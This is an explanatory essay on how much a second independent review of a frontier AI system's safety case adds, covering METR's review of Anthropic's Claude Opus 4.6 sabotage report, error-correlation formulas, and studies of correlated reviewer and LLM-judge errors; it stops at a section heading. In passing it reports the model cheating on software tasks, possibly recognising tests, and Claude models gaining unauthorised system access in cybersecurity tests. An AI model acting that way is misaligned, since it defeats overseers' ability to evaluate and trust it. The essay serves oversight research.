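# When a second independent reviewer of an AI system adds information

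## What a second review is and how reviews differ

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, then argue in writing that the model is safe enough to use. A second review is any later check of that work by another team in the company, an outside evaluator, a government institute, a hired auditor or another AI model. It resembles a second opinion in medicine or an outside audit of a firm's accounts. In 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to let outside reviewers work inside the company. If both reviewers read the same evidence with the same blind spots, their agreement adds almost no information.

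In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. On February 11 it sent the unredacted report to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models at or near the state of the art. METR's staff asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and returned a draft review two weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the risk.

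If METR had simply agreed with Anthropic's report, someone who had already read that report would have had little reason to change their mind, unless they believed METR would have objected had something been wrong. The details of METR's review are more informative. METR knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a battery of tests for harmful goals, had not caught. When METR ran Opus 4.6 on its own software tasks, it found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, against five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two. METR also suspected that the model could often tell when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It therefore marked itself "uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four main claims,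 that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

Another finding needed no special access. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic cited a staff survey in which none of 16 participants thought that it could within three months. METR compared this claim with Anthropic's published system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, and found that three of the 16 had at first called replacement likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had applied. Here METR mainly contributed the labour of comparing the documents, which any patient reader could have done.

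METR sometimes withholds agreement. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that another Anthropic document from the same month does not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. This gives readers more reason to take notice when METR does agree.

### Reviewers, faults, misses and false alarms

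The *first reviewer* is the person, team, organisation or AI model that gives the first verdict, and the *second reviewer* is the one whose verdict is added to it. The developer's own assessment can count as the first verdict, which makes Anthropic the first reviewer in the Opus 4.6 case and METR the second. This numbering is partly a convention, because an internal Anthropic team had also drafted a review of the report, and METR saw that draft too.

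A *fault* is a property of the system, or an error in the argument for its safety, that a review ought to find. The cheating is a fault in the model. The account of the survey is a fault in the argument, and would be one even if the model turned out to be harmless. A *miss* is a fault that a reviewer fails to report, for any reason. A reviewer who sees a fault and keeps quiet has missed it, just like one who never looked.

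A *false alarm* is a report of a fault that does not exist. METR came close to raising one after Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research tasks less often than earlier models. METR objected that nobody had analysed why, but withdrew the objection when Anthropic explained the cause in private. First reviewers also raise false alarms. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at slipping suspicious side tasks into ordinary work, then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated this skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill and slightly more worried about undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

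### Three meanings of independence

"Independent" can refer to any of three properties, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

One form of independence is freedom from the developer's interests, meaning that the reviewer neither gains when the model passes nor loses when it fails. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Such conditions are hard to write well. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, because its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating for a job there would not be covered. By comparison,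 the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Independence can also be statistical, meaning that the second reviewer's errors do not coincide with the first's. This is a property of the pair of reviewers, and no contract or disclosure form can establish it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes something similar when it credits outside assessors with "methodological independence", while granting that internal teams know their own systems better. METR applied the same idea to AI reviewers when it advised Anthropic to use several different language models to scan training tasks for incentives to seek power, since a single model might overlook something important.

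The remaining meaning of "independent" concerns evidence. A reviewer may use material that the developer did not select, as METR did when it counted cheating on its own tasks, or may rely on what the developer chose to write down. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a review for METR of a later Anthropic report. The reviewers were outside Anthropic but used only that report as evidence.

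Other reviewers have close access but are paid by the company they review. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). They can watch a model in training and question the staff, so they don't have to rely on a finished report. Anthropic has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

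A second reviewer who is independent of the developer and gathers new evidence can still make the same errors as the first. For example, a university laboratory with no ties to any developer might collect its own transcripts of a model at work and have Claude Opus 4.5 grade them. Anthropic used that same model to grade some of the scenarios in which it tempted Opus 4.6 to misbehave, so both reviewers would miss whatever Opus 4.5 tends to overlook. A second team inside Anthropic might catch more by rereading the company's transcripts with an unrelated model, even without outside funding or new data.

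Whether a second verdict adds information depends on whether the reviewers make separate errors. The other two properties matter largely because they make separate errors more likely. A reviewer who depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to stay silent about things the developer would prefer to leave out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Each omission may have been reasonable, but if many reviewers apply the same filter, they will leave out the same things.

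### Six design choices

Whoever commissions a second review settles six matters, on purpose or by default.

| Design choice | The contrast |
|---|---|
| Evidence source | Material that the developer hands over, or material that the reviewer gathers |
| Testing method | The developer's tests over again, or tests of a different kind |
| Reviewer role | Someone the developer employs or hires, or someone whom another party appoints and pays |
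| Stance | Adversarial, trying to break the safety case, or constructive, helping to repair it |
| Authority | Advice that the developer may ignore, or a verdict that binds it |
| Timing | Before the developer trains, uses or releases the model, or afterwards |

The Opus 4.6 review used mostly the developer's evidence, with some of METR's own measurements as background. METR focused on the argument and ran no new tests for the review. Its stance was largely constructive. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR had no authority, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. By the time of the review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks.

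Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood, separates generating facts, such as by testing for dangerous capabilities or trying to break into a company's systems, from analysing evidence, such as by reviewing a developer's risk report. He suspects that the two need different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He also separates producing an assessment from reviewing someone else's. He classes METR's sabotage review as evidence analysis, which fairly describes what METR set out to do. But some of the review's most telling material, the cheating counts, came from facts that METR had generated for another purpose, and an analyst who had never run the model would have had less evidence to support objections.

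### Who reviews frontier systems in late 2026

Developers' own staff still do most of the checking. Among outsiders, Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, while OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's task is the clearest example of a second review. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have each agreed with the White House to hire an auditor by December 31. AI models now do reviews too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published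 in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

### Information and the other uses of a review

A second verdict carries information if it shifts the probabilities of a well-informed reader, meaning one who already knows the first verdict, the public evidence and the reviewer's habits. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds of a fault after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict | fault) / P(verdict | no fault)

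Both probabilities on the right are conditional on the first reviewer's verdict. In an invented example, a reader of a developer's favourable report still sees a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. A second reviewer objects in 60 per cent of cases where the developer has missed such a fault, and in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. An objection then raises the reader's estimate to 40 per cent, and an endorsement lowers it to just under 5 per cent. If the reviewer instead endorses nine models in ten whether or not they have a fault, the ratio is 1 for either verdict and the estimate stays at 10 per cent. By this standard, the uneventful weeks after Opus 4.6's release were more useful to METR than to its readers, who could already see that nothing had gone wrong.

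A reviewer's power over a developer is separate from the information its review adds. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The lack of authority may be enough to show that METR is not a check, but it does not show that METR's findings are uninformative, since a reviewer with no power can still publish a fact that changes what a reader believes. Closeness and thin staffing can reduce how much a review tells readers, because both make the reviewer more likely to miss problems.

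A review may also reassure customers, investors and officials, who often cannot judge a safety case themselves, whatever the review's quality. The gap between how much a review reassures readers and how much it informs them widens when they cannot see the grounds for its verdict. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Such a verdict can still inform readers, but they can tell how much only if they have some idea how often the reviewer is right. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) explains that this is hard to know because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and because companies rarely make claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute.

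The expectation of a review can act as a deterrent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer who expects outside scrutiny may invest in safeguards earlier. Preparing for a review can also uncover problems, whatever the reviewer concludes. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed, which they came across while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

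Finally, a review can give a company legal protection. Brundage and colleagues count this among the benefits of auditing, because the standard of care for deploying frontier AI is unsettled and a company that relied on a recognised outside assessment can later show a court that it took reasonable care. The reviewer who endorses nine models in ten, whether or not they are faulty, might also provide that protection if the court accepted the assessment as sound practice.

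## How much a second verdict is worth when errors are shared

A second reviewer can catch only faults that the first missed. If a developer has already passed its own AI system, an outside team's overall record therefore matters less than how often it catches faults the developer missed. The two can differ greatly when both reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

In an invented population of 1,000 AI systems, 100 have a serious fault and 900 are sound. Two reviewers examine every system, and each misses 20 per cent of the faulty systems and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the sound ones. The first reviewer passes 20 faulty systems and 810 sound ones, so a system that passes has a 20 in 830 chance of being faulty, or 2.4 per cent. How much a second pass lowers that chance depends on how many of those 20 faulty systems the second reviewer also passes.

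### The chance that both reviewers miss

Let pA and pB be the probabilities that reviewers A and B miss a fault that is present. If their misses are independent, both miss with probability pA·pB, which is 4 per cent in the example. To allow for shared errors, give each reviewer a variable that equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A's variable has mean pA and standard deviation √(pA(1−pA)), and likewise for B. The covariance of the two variables is P(both miss) − pA·pB. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation ρ, and rearranging gives

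P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this relation to audits of AI agents. When both reviewers have the same miss rate p, it simplifies to p² + ρp(1−p), and the conditional catch rate, the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds, becomes (1−p)(1−ρ). The same formula covers false alarms, with the false-alarm rate in place of p. The table assumes the same ρ for misses and false alarms.

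| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems that both pass, of 100 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound systems that both pass, of 900 | 729 | 769.5 | 810 |
| Chance of a fault after two passes | 0.55% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Conditional catch rate | 80% | 40% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.5, a reviewer who finds 80 per cent of all faults finds only 40 per cent of those the first reviewer missed. At ρ = 1, the second review adds no information.

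A correlation of 1 is possible only if the two miss rates are equal. Suppose A misses 20 per cent of faults, B misses 10 per cent, and A misses everything that B misses. The formula then gives ρ = 0.67, the highest value these two rates allow. If B reviews first, A catches nothing that B missed, but if A reviews first, B catches half of A's misses. So the second reviewer may add nothing even when ρ is moderate, and the order of the reviewers can matter.

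### Why agreement is a poor guide

The correlation in the formula is between the two reviewers' misses on faulty systems, or between their false alarms on sound ones. It leaves out the agreement that comes from both reviewers being right, which would make two perfect reviewers agree every time. In the example with ρ = 0, the reviewers both pass 733 of the 1,000 systems and both flag 73, so they agree on 81 per cent. Their verdicts across all the systems have a correlation of 0.31, even though their errors are independent.

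Competent reviewers often agree because they are both right, so treating raw agreement as a sign of shared errors would penalize them for being competent. Independence therefore has to hold given the true state of the system.

A high rate of agreement does not show that the reviewers' errors are independent. At ρ = 0.5, the two reviewers agree on 90 per cent of systems. A better pair, with independent errors, a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, would also agree on 90 per cent. An observer who sees the verdicts but not which systems were faulty cannot use the agreement rate to tell the two pairs apart.

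### Information in bits

Conditional mutual information measures how much a second verdict reduces uncertainty for someone who already knows the first. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a fault with probability q it is

H(q) = −q·log₂(q) − (1−q)·log₂(1−q)

This equals one bit when q is 50 per cent and zero when the answer is certain. Write F for whether the system has a fault, and V₁ and V₂ for the two verdicts. After a first pass, the information in the second verdict is

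I(F; V₂ | V₁ = pass) = H(F | V₁ = pass) − the average of H(F | V₁ = pass, V₂) over the second verdict

The full conditional mutual information also averages over the first reviewer's possible verdicts, but the case of most interest here is a system that reviewer has passed.

A 2.4 per cent chance of a fault corresponds to 0.164 bits of uncertainty. If errors are independent, the second reviewer passes 733 of the 830 remaining systems and flags 97, of which 16 are faulty. The chance of a fault falls to 0.55 per cent for the systems that pass and rises to 16.5 per cent for those flagged. The average uncertainty falls to 0.119 bits, so the second verdict removes about 0.045 bits, or 28 per cent of the uncertainty. At ρ = 0.5 it removes about 0.018 bits, or 11 per cent, and at ρ = 1 it removes none.

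An objection from the correlated reviewer is as informative as one from the independent reviewer. At ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer flags 48.5 of the 830 systems on average, 8 of them faulty, which is again 16.5 per cent. The percentage is the same because the correlation halves both the useful objections and the false alarms. The second reviewer's endorsement is less informative, because this reviewer endorses 12 faulty systems where the independent one would endorse 4.

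That result depends on false alarms being as correlated as misses. If the reviewers shared only their misses, the second reviewer would flag 8 faulty systems and 81 sound ones, so a flagged system would have only a 9 per cent chance of being faulty. A reader of real reviews would therefore want to know how much the reviewers share both kinds of error.

### Either reviewer may flag, or both must

One rule for turning two verdicts into one decision is to stop a system if either reviewer flags it. Another is to stop it only if both do. The table gives the expected results of each rule for the same 1,000 systems.

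| Rule | Faulty systems let through, of 100 | Sound systems stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20 | 90 |
| Either may flag, ρ = 0 | 4 | 171 |
| Either may flag, ρ = 0.5 | 12 | 130.5 |
| Both must flag, ρ = 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Both must flag, ρ = 0.5 | 28 | 49.5 |

If a flag from either reviewer is enough to stop a system, adding a second reviewer whose errors are independent cuts the number of faulty systems that pass from 20 to 4, but nearly doubles the number of sound systems stopped. Correlation between the reviewers' errors weakens both effects, and at ρ = 1 both rules give the same result as one reviewer alone.

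If an objection counts only when both reviewers flag the fault, adding a second reviewer makes the process worse at catching faults, however good that reviewer is, because either reviewer can cancel the other's correct objection by not flagging the fault. Shared misses reduce this loss, since reviewers who catch the same faults cancel fewer of each other's objections. The rule's benefit is fewer false alarms, but that benefit shrinks when both reviewers tend to raise the same ones. Whether this rule is better than letting either reviewer object alone depends on how much harm a wrongful release and a needless delay would do. But a second reviewer brought in to find missed faults needs to be able to object alone.

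### The effective number of reviewers

If one extra reviewer with correlated errors adds little, a developer might add several. To see how much a panel is worth, give each of n reviewers the same miss rate p and each pair the same correlation ρ. Each miss variable has variance p(1−p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1−p). The variance of the panel's average is therefore

p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

For a panel with independent errors it would be p(1−p) divided by the number of reviewers. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

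n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If the errors of n equally accurate reviewers have pairwise correlation ρ, their verdicts are together worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82, and no panel is worth more than two. At ρ = 0.1, the limit is ten.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household give a pollster less information than ten interviews in different towns. Clemen and Winkler modelled experts who give numerical estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), focusing on errors that follow a joint normal distribution. If n experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation ρ, the best combination of their estimates is exactly as precise as n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent estimates.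 Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and that even an unlimited number of sources can leave a decision-maker well short of perfect information. The formula also applies to AI reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a panel of nine language models at 2.18 effective votes.

The effective number measures how reliable an average is, so it suits a panel whose scores are averaged. Safety reviewers often need to ensure instead that at least one of them notices the fault. With three or more reviewers, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often they all miss it.

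### The floor set by a shared component

Reviewers may share a component, such as a language model that grades transcripts, a set of logs or a battery of tests. Suppose that this component hides a fraction γ of faults from everyone who relies on it. On the remaining faults the reviewers miss independently, each with probability q. Then

p = γ + (1−γ)q

P(all n miss) = γ + (1−γ)qⁿ

As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same, so adding reviewers who share the component cannot bring the chance of a miss below γ. If there are several shared components and each hides faults independently of the others, γ is 1 − (1−γ₁)(1−γ₂)…, which rises with each added component. The common-cause share, γ/p, is the fraction of a reviewer's misses that the shared component causes. Reliability engineers call it the beta factor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander borrowed it for AI audits.

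In this model ρ = γ(1−q)/p. In the running example, p = 20 per cent and ρ = 0.5, so q = 10 per cent, γ = 11.1 per cent, and 56 per cent of each reviewer's misses have a common cause. Out of 100 faults, one reviewer misses 20, two together miss 12, and three miss 11.2. Any number of further reviewers would catch at most about 0.1 more. If the second reviewer were instead an outsider who did not use the shared component, missed 20 per cent of faults and erred independently of the first, the pair would miss only 4. Even if the outsider missed 55 per cent of faults, the pair would miss 11.0, slightly fewer than an unlimited number of reviewers with the shared component.

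How much a second reviewer catches depends heavily on the common-cause share. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that, at a miss rate of 10 per cent, the second reviewer would catch 9.9 per cent of what the first missed if the share is 90 per cent, and 85.9 per cent if it is 5 per cent. They assumed the higher share for an auditor from the same model family as the system under audit, and the lower share for one built from several vendors' models plus a fixed rule-based check. The catch rates follow from these assumptions and were not measured on real auditors.

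### Why reviewers with nothing in common still err together

Removing every shared component does not bring ρ to zero, because some faults are harder to find than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for programs. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x), which they called the intensity of coincident errors, is the proportion of these programs that would fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the idea to fault detection, where θ(i) is the chance that one application of a method misses fault i.

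Suppose that two reviewers use the same method and, on any given fault, err independently. Both then miss fault i with probability θ(i)². Averaging over faults gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss a fault if their errors are independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent. Similarly, a first reviewer's miss is evidence that the fault is hard to find, which makes a second miss more likely.

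The excess can be large. In the running example, suppose every reviewer always finds two-thirds of the faults and has a 60 per cent chance of missing each of the others. Each reviewer then misses 20 per cent of all faults, and two reviewers both miss 12 per cent. This again gives ρ = 0.5, even though there is no shared component.

For two reviewers, hard faults and a shared component thus give the same figures, but the figures differ when more reviewers are added. With hard faults, three reviewers all miss 7.2 per cent of faults and nine all miss 0.3 per cent. With the shared component, the figures are 11.2 and 11.1 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that, in their model, data on pairs of reviewers give only an upper bound on the floor, and that telling the two explanations apart requires panels of at least three. A developer who knows only that two reviewers have a correlation of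 0.5 cannot tell whether seven more would find almost none or almost all of the remaining faults.

Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case where programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. They calculated that a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. Similarly, a majority vote among reviewers would pass most of the faults that most reviewers overlook, and a larger panel would do so more reliably.

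### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of whether work done separately produces independent errors comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models write code cheaply. The method's promise had depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

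*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the study, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

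Six of the 27 programs never failed, and another 17 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. The difference is too large to be chance (z = 100.51).

One pair of programs from their results shows that an accurate program can be useless as a check on another. A Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed on every one of those cases. The California program was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures. The correlation between the two programs' failures was only about 0.59, because the California program also failed on 613 cases that the Virginia program got right.

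Separating the programmers and using experienced ones did little to prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common turned up at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

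The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attributed the result to a casual programming process, inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow variety among the programs. In a UCLA experiment with a stricter process, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults that the programmers removed before the programs were accepted for the study.

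Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their programs had failed on 0.07 per cent of cases on average, against 27 per cent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they granted that Kelly's inputs may have been harder. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The UCLA experiment had not tested for that. A NASA-led study had, and Kelly was one of its authors; it was published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). It used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

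Knight and Leveson make the stronger case on the narrow question of independence, since their critics offered no statistical test that contradicted theirs. Knight and Leveson limited their claim to that question and warned that other problems might give other results. Their programmers were students, and the programs ran to about 1,000 lines at most. Writing a program is also a different task from reviewing an AI system, so the size of the effect may differ for reviewers.

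Extra versions still helped in the experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a vote among three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, caution that this was only an average and that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They conclude that if two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, we can't simply assume that the pair will fail once in a million. The pair's failure rate has to be measured. That may be impossible for extremely rare failures, because experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low rates, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

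### Deliberately different methods

Knight and Leveson let differences between the programs arise by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the teams must use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for two reviewers the result is

P(both miss) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

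Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this covariance can be negative. This happens when the faults that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two reviewers then miss fewer faults together than they would with independent errors.

Suppose that half the faults in the running example are in a model's behaviour, like the cheating that METR counted in Claude Opus 4.6, and half are in the documents, like the overly favourable description of a staff survey in Anthropic's report. Reviewer A runs tests and misses 5 per cent of the faults in behaviour and 35 per cent of those in documents. Reviewer B reads closely and misses 35 per cent of the faults in behaviour and 5 per cent of those in documents. Each misses 20 per cent overall, but together they miss only 1.75 per cent. Two reviewers with the same overall rate and independent errors would miss 4 per cent, and two who both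 work like A would miss 6.25 per cent.

Using two different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, an A–B pair misses no more faults than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. So when a person doesn't know which of two equally good methods suits the faults at hand, using both is better on average than picking one at random and using it twice.

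There is little evidence that real methods do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment, but researchers had planted the errors in that experiment, and Littlewood and colleagues regard it as rather contrived. The prospects look better for reviewing than for programming, since reviewers can choose methods that target different kinds of fault. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues agreed, and expected the difficulty of finding faults to be easier to measure than the difficulty of writing a correct program. They also caution that a method can find many faults and still do little for reliability if those faults seldom cause a failure. So a second reviewer who reports a dozen trivial problems may add less safety than one who reports a single serious one.

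### When the weaker reviewer is the better choice

Suppose that the developer in the running example can afford one more review after the first reviewer, who misses 20 per cent of faults. One candidate misses only 10 per cent but works much like the first reviewer, with ρ = 0.5. The other misses 30 per cent, but its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. The chances that a fault gets past both reviewers are

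strong but similar: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.08

weak but different: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The weaker candidate finds 70 per cent of the first reviewer's misses and the stronger one finds 60 per cent. Suppose both have a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and each candidate's false alarms are as correlated with the first reviewer's as its misses are. If both the first reviewer and the candidate pass the system, the chance that it has a fault is then 0.8 per cent with the weaker candidate and 1.0 per cent with the stronger one.

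Choosing the weaker but more different candidate also means stopping more sound systems. If either reviewer may stop a system, the different reviewer's separate false alarms raise the number of sound systems stopped to 171 in 900, against 130.5 with the similar reviewer. The different reviewer also loses its advantage if it misses too many faults. At a miss rate of 40 per cent the two candidates tie, and at 50 per cent, 10 faults in 100 get through with the different one, against 8 with the similar one. Littlewood and colleagues note that in software, two mediocre methods can beat the two best ones if they differ enough, but a very different second method can also be so poor that repeating the good one works better. Whoever picks the second reviewer therefore needs the miss rates and an estimate of ρ, which a candidate's own track record cannot provide.

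## How far AI and human reviewers make the same mistakes

A review of a whole AI system has no answer key, so nobody can count the faults that two reviews both missed. The best measurements of shared errors come from smaller tasks with known answers: pairs of sentences, exam questions, texts marked against a rubric, and scientific papers with planted errors. Most of the reviewers in these studies are language models.

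### Nine judges and 100 human answers per item

The nine models that Kohli valued at 2.18 effective votes came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The main test used 1,000 items, drawn equally from those with high, moderate and low agreement among people.

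Individual judges were wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges under the effective-number formula. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but nobody could have identified that judge without the answer key. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

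All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. With independent errors, about 0.02 per cent of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

The panel has one benefit that the majority vote does not show. The average judge was wrong on 325 of the 1,000 items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 51. If a reliable person settled every item on which the judges disagreed, the only errors left would be the 29 items on which all nine gave the same wrong answer. But that person would have to settle 681 items.

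Some of this overlap could come from items that are hard for anyone. To allow for that, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed. Kohli then simulated a panel in which each judge kept its usual pattern of errors within each group but erred independently of the others. The simulated panel was right on about 94 per cent of items, 22 percentage points higher than the real one. Difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of that gap, or 13.5 per cent with ten groups instead of three.

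This baseline corrects only for difficulty that shows up as human disagreement. An item can be easy for people and still mislead most language models, in which case the baseline counts the shared errors as dependence between the judges. Kohli calculated the figure of 2.18 from the raw correlations, with no correction for difficulty. The answer key is also debatable in places. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the labellers had chosen the answer marked correct.

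Varying item difficulty explains the overlap among Kohli's nine judges far better than a single shared blind spot does. If the judges were interchangeable, with Kohli's average error rate and correlation, a single shared blind spot would make all nine wrong on about 158 items and all nine right on about 116. If difficulty instead varied smoothly, following a beta distribution, all nine would be wrong on about 47 and right on about 288. Kohli counted 51 and 290. This is mostly difficulty for language models, since human disagreement accounts for so little of the overlap. The better fit of varying difficulty also implies that further judges would still find a few more errors, provided that one correct judge is enough to flag an error.

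People's mistakes overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the three datasets, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison favours people because the human majority defined the correct answer, and a mistake that most people made therefore counted as correct. Kohli also built the human panels by drawing labels from the pooled answers, as if the labellers were interchangeable, so the result cannot show whether particular people, such as colleagues with the same training, make the same mistakes.

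### Developer, architecture and accuracy

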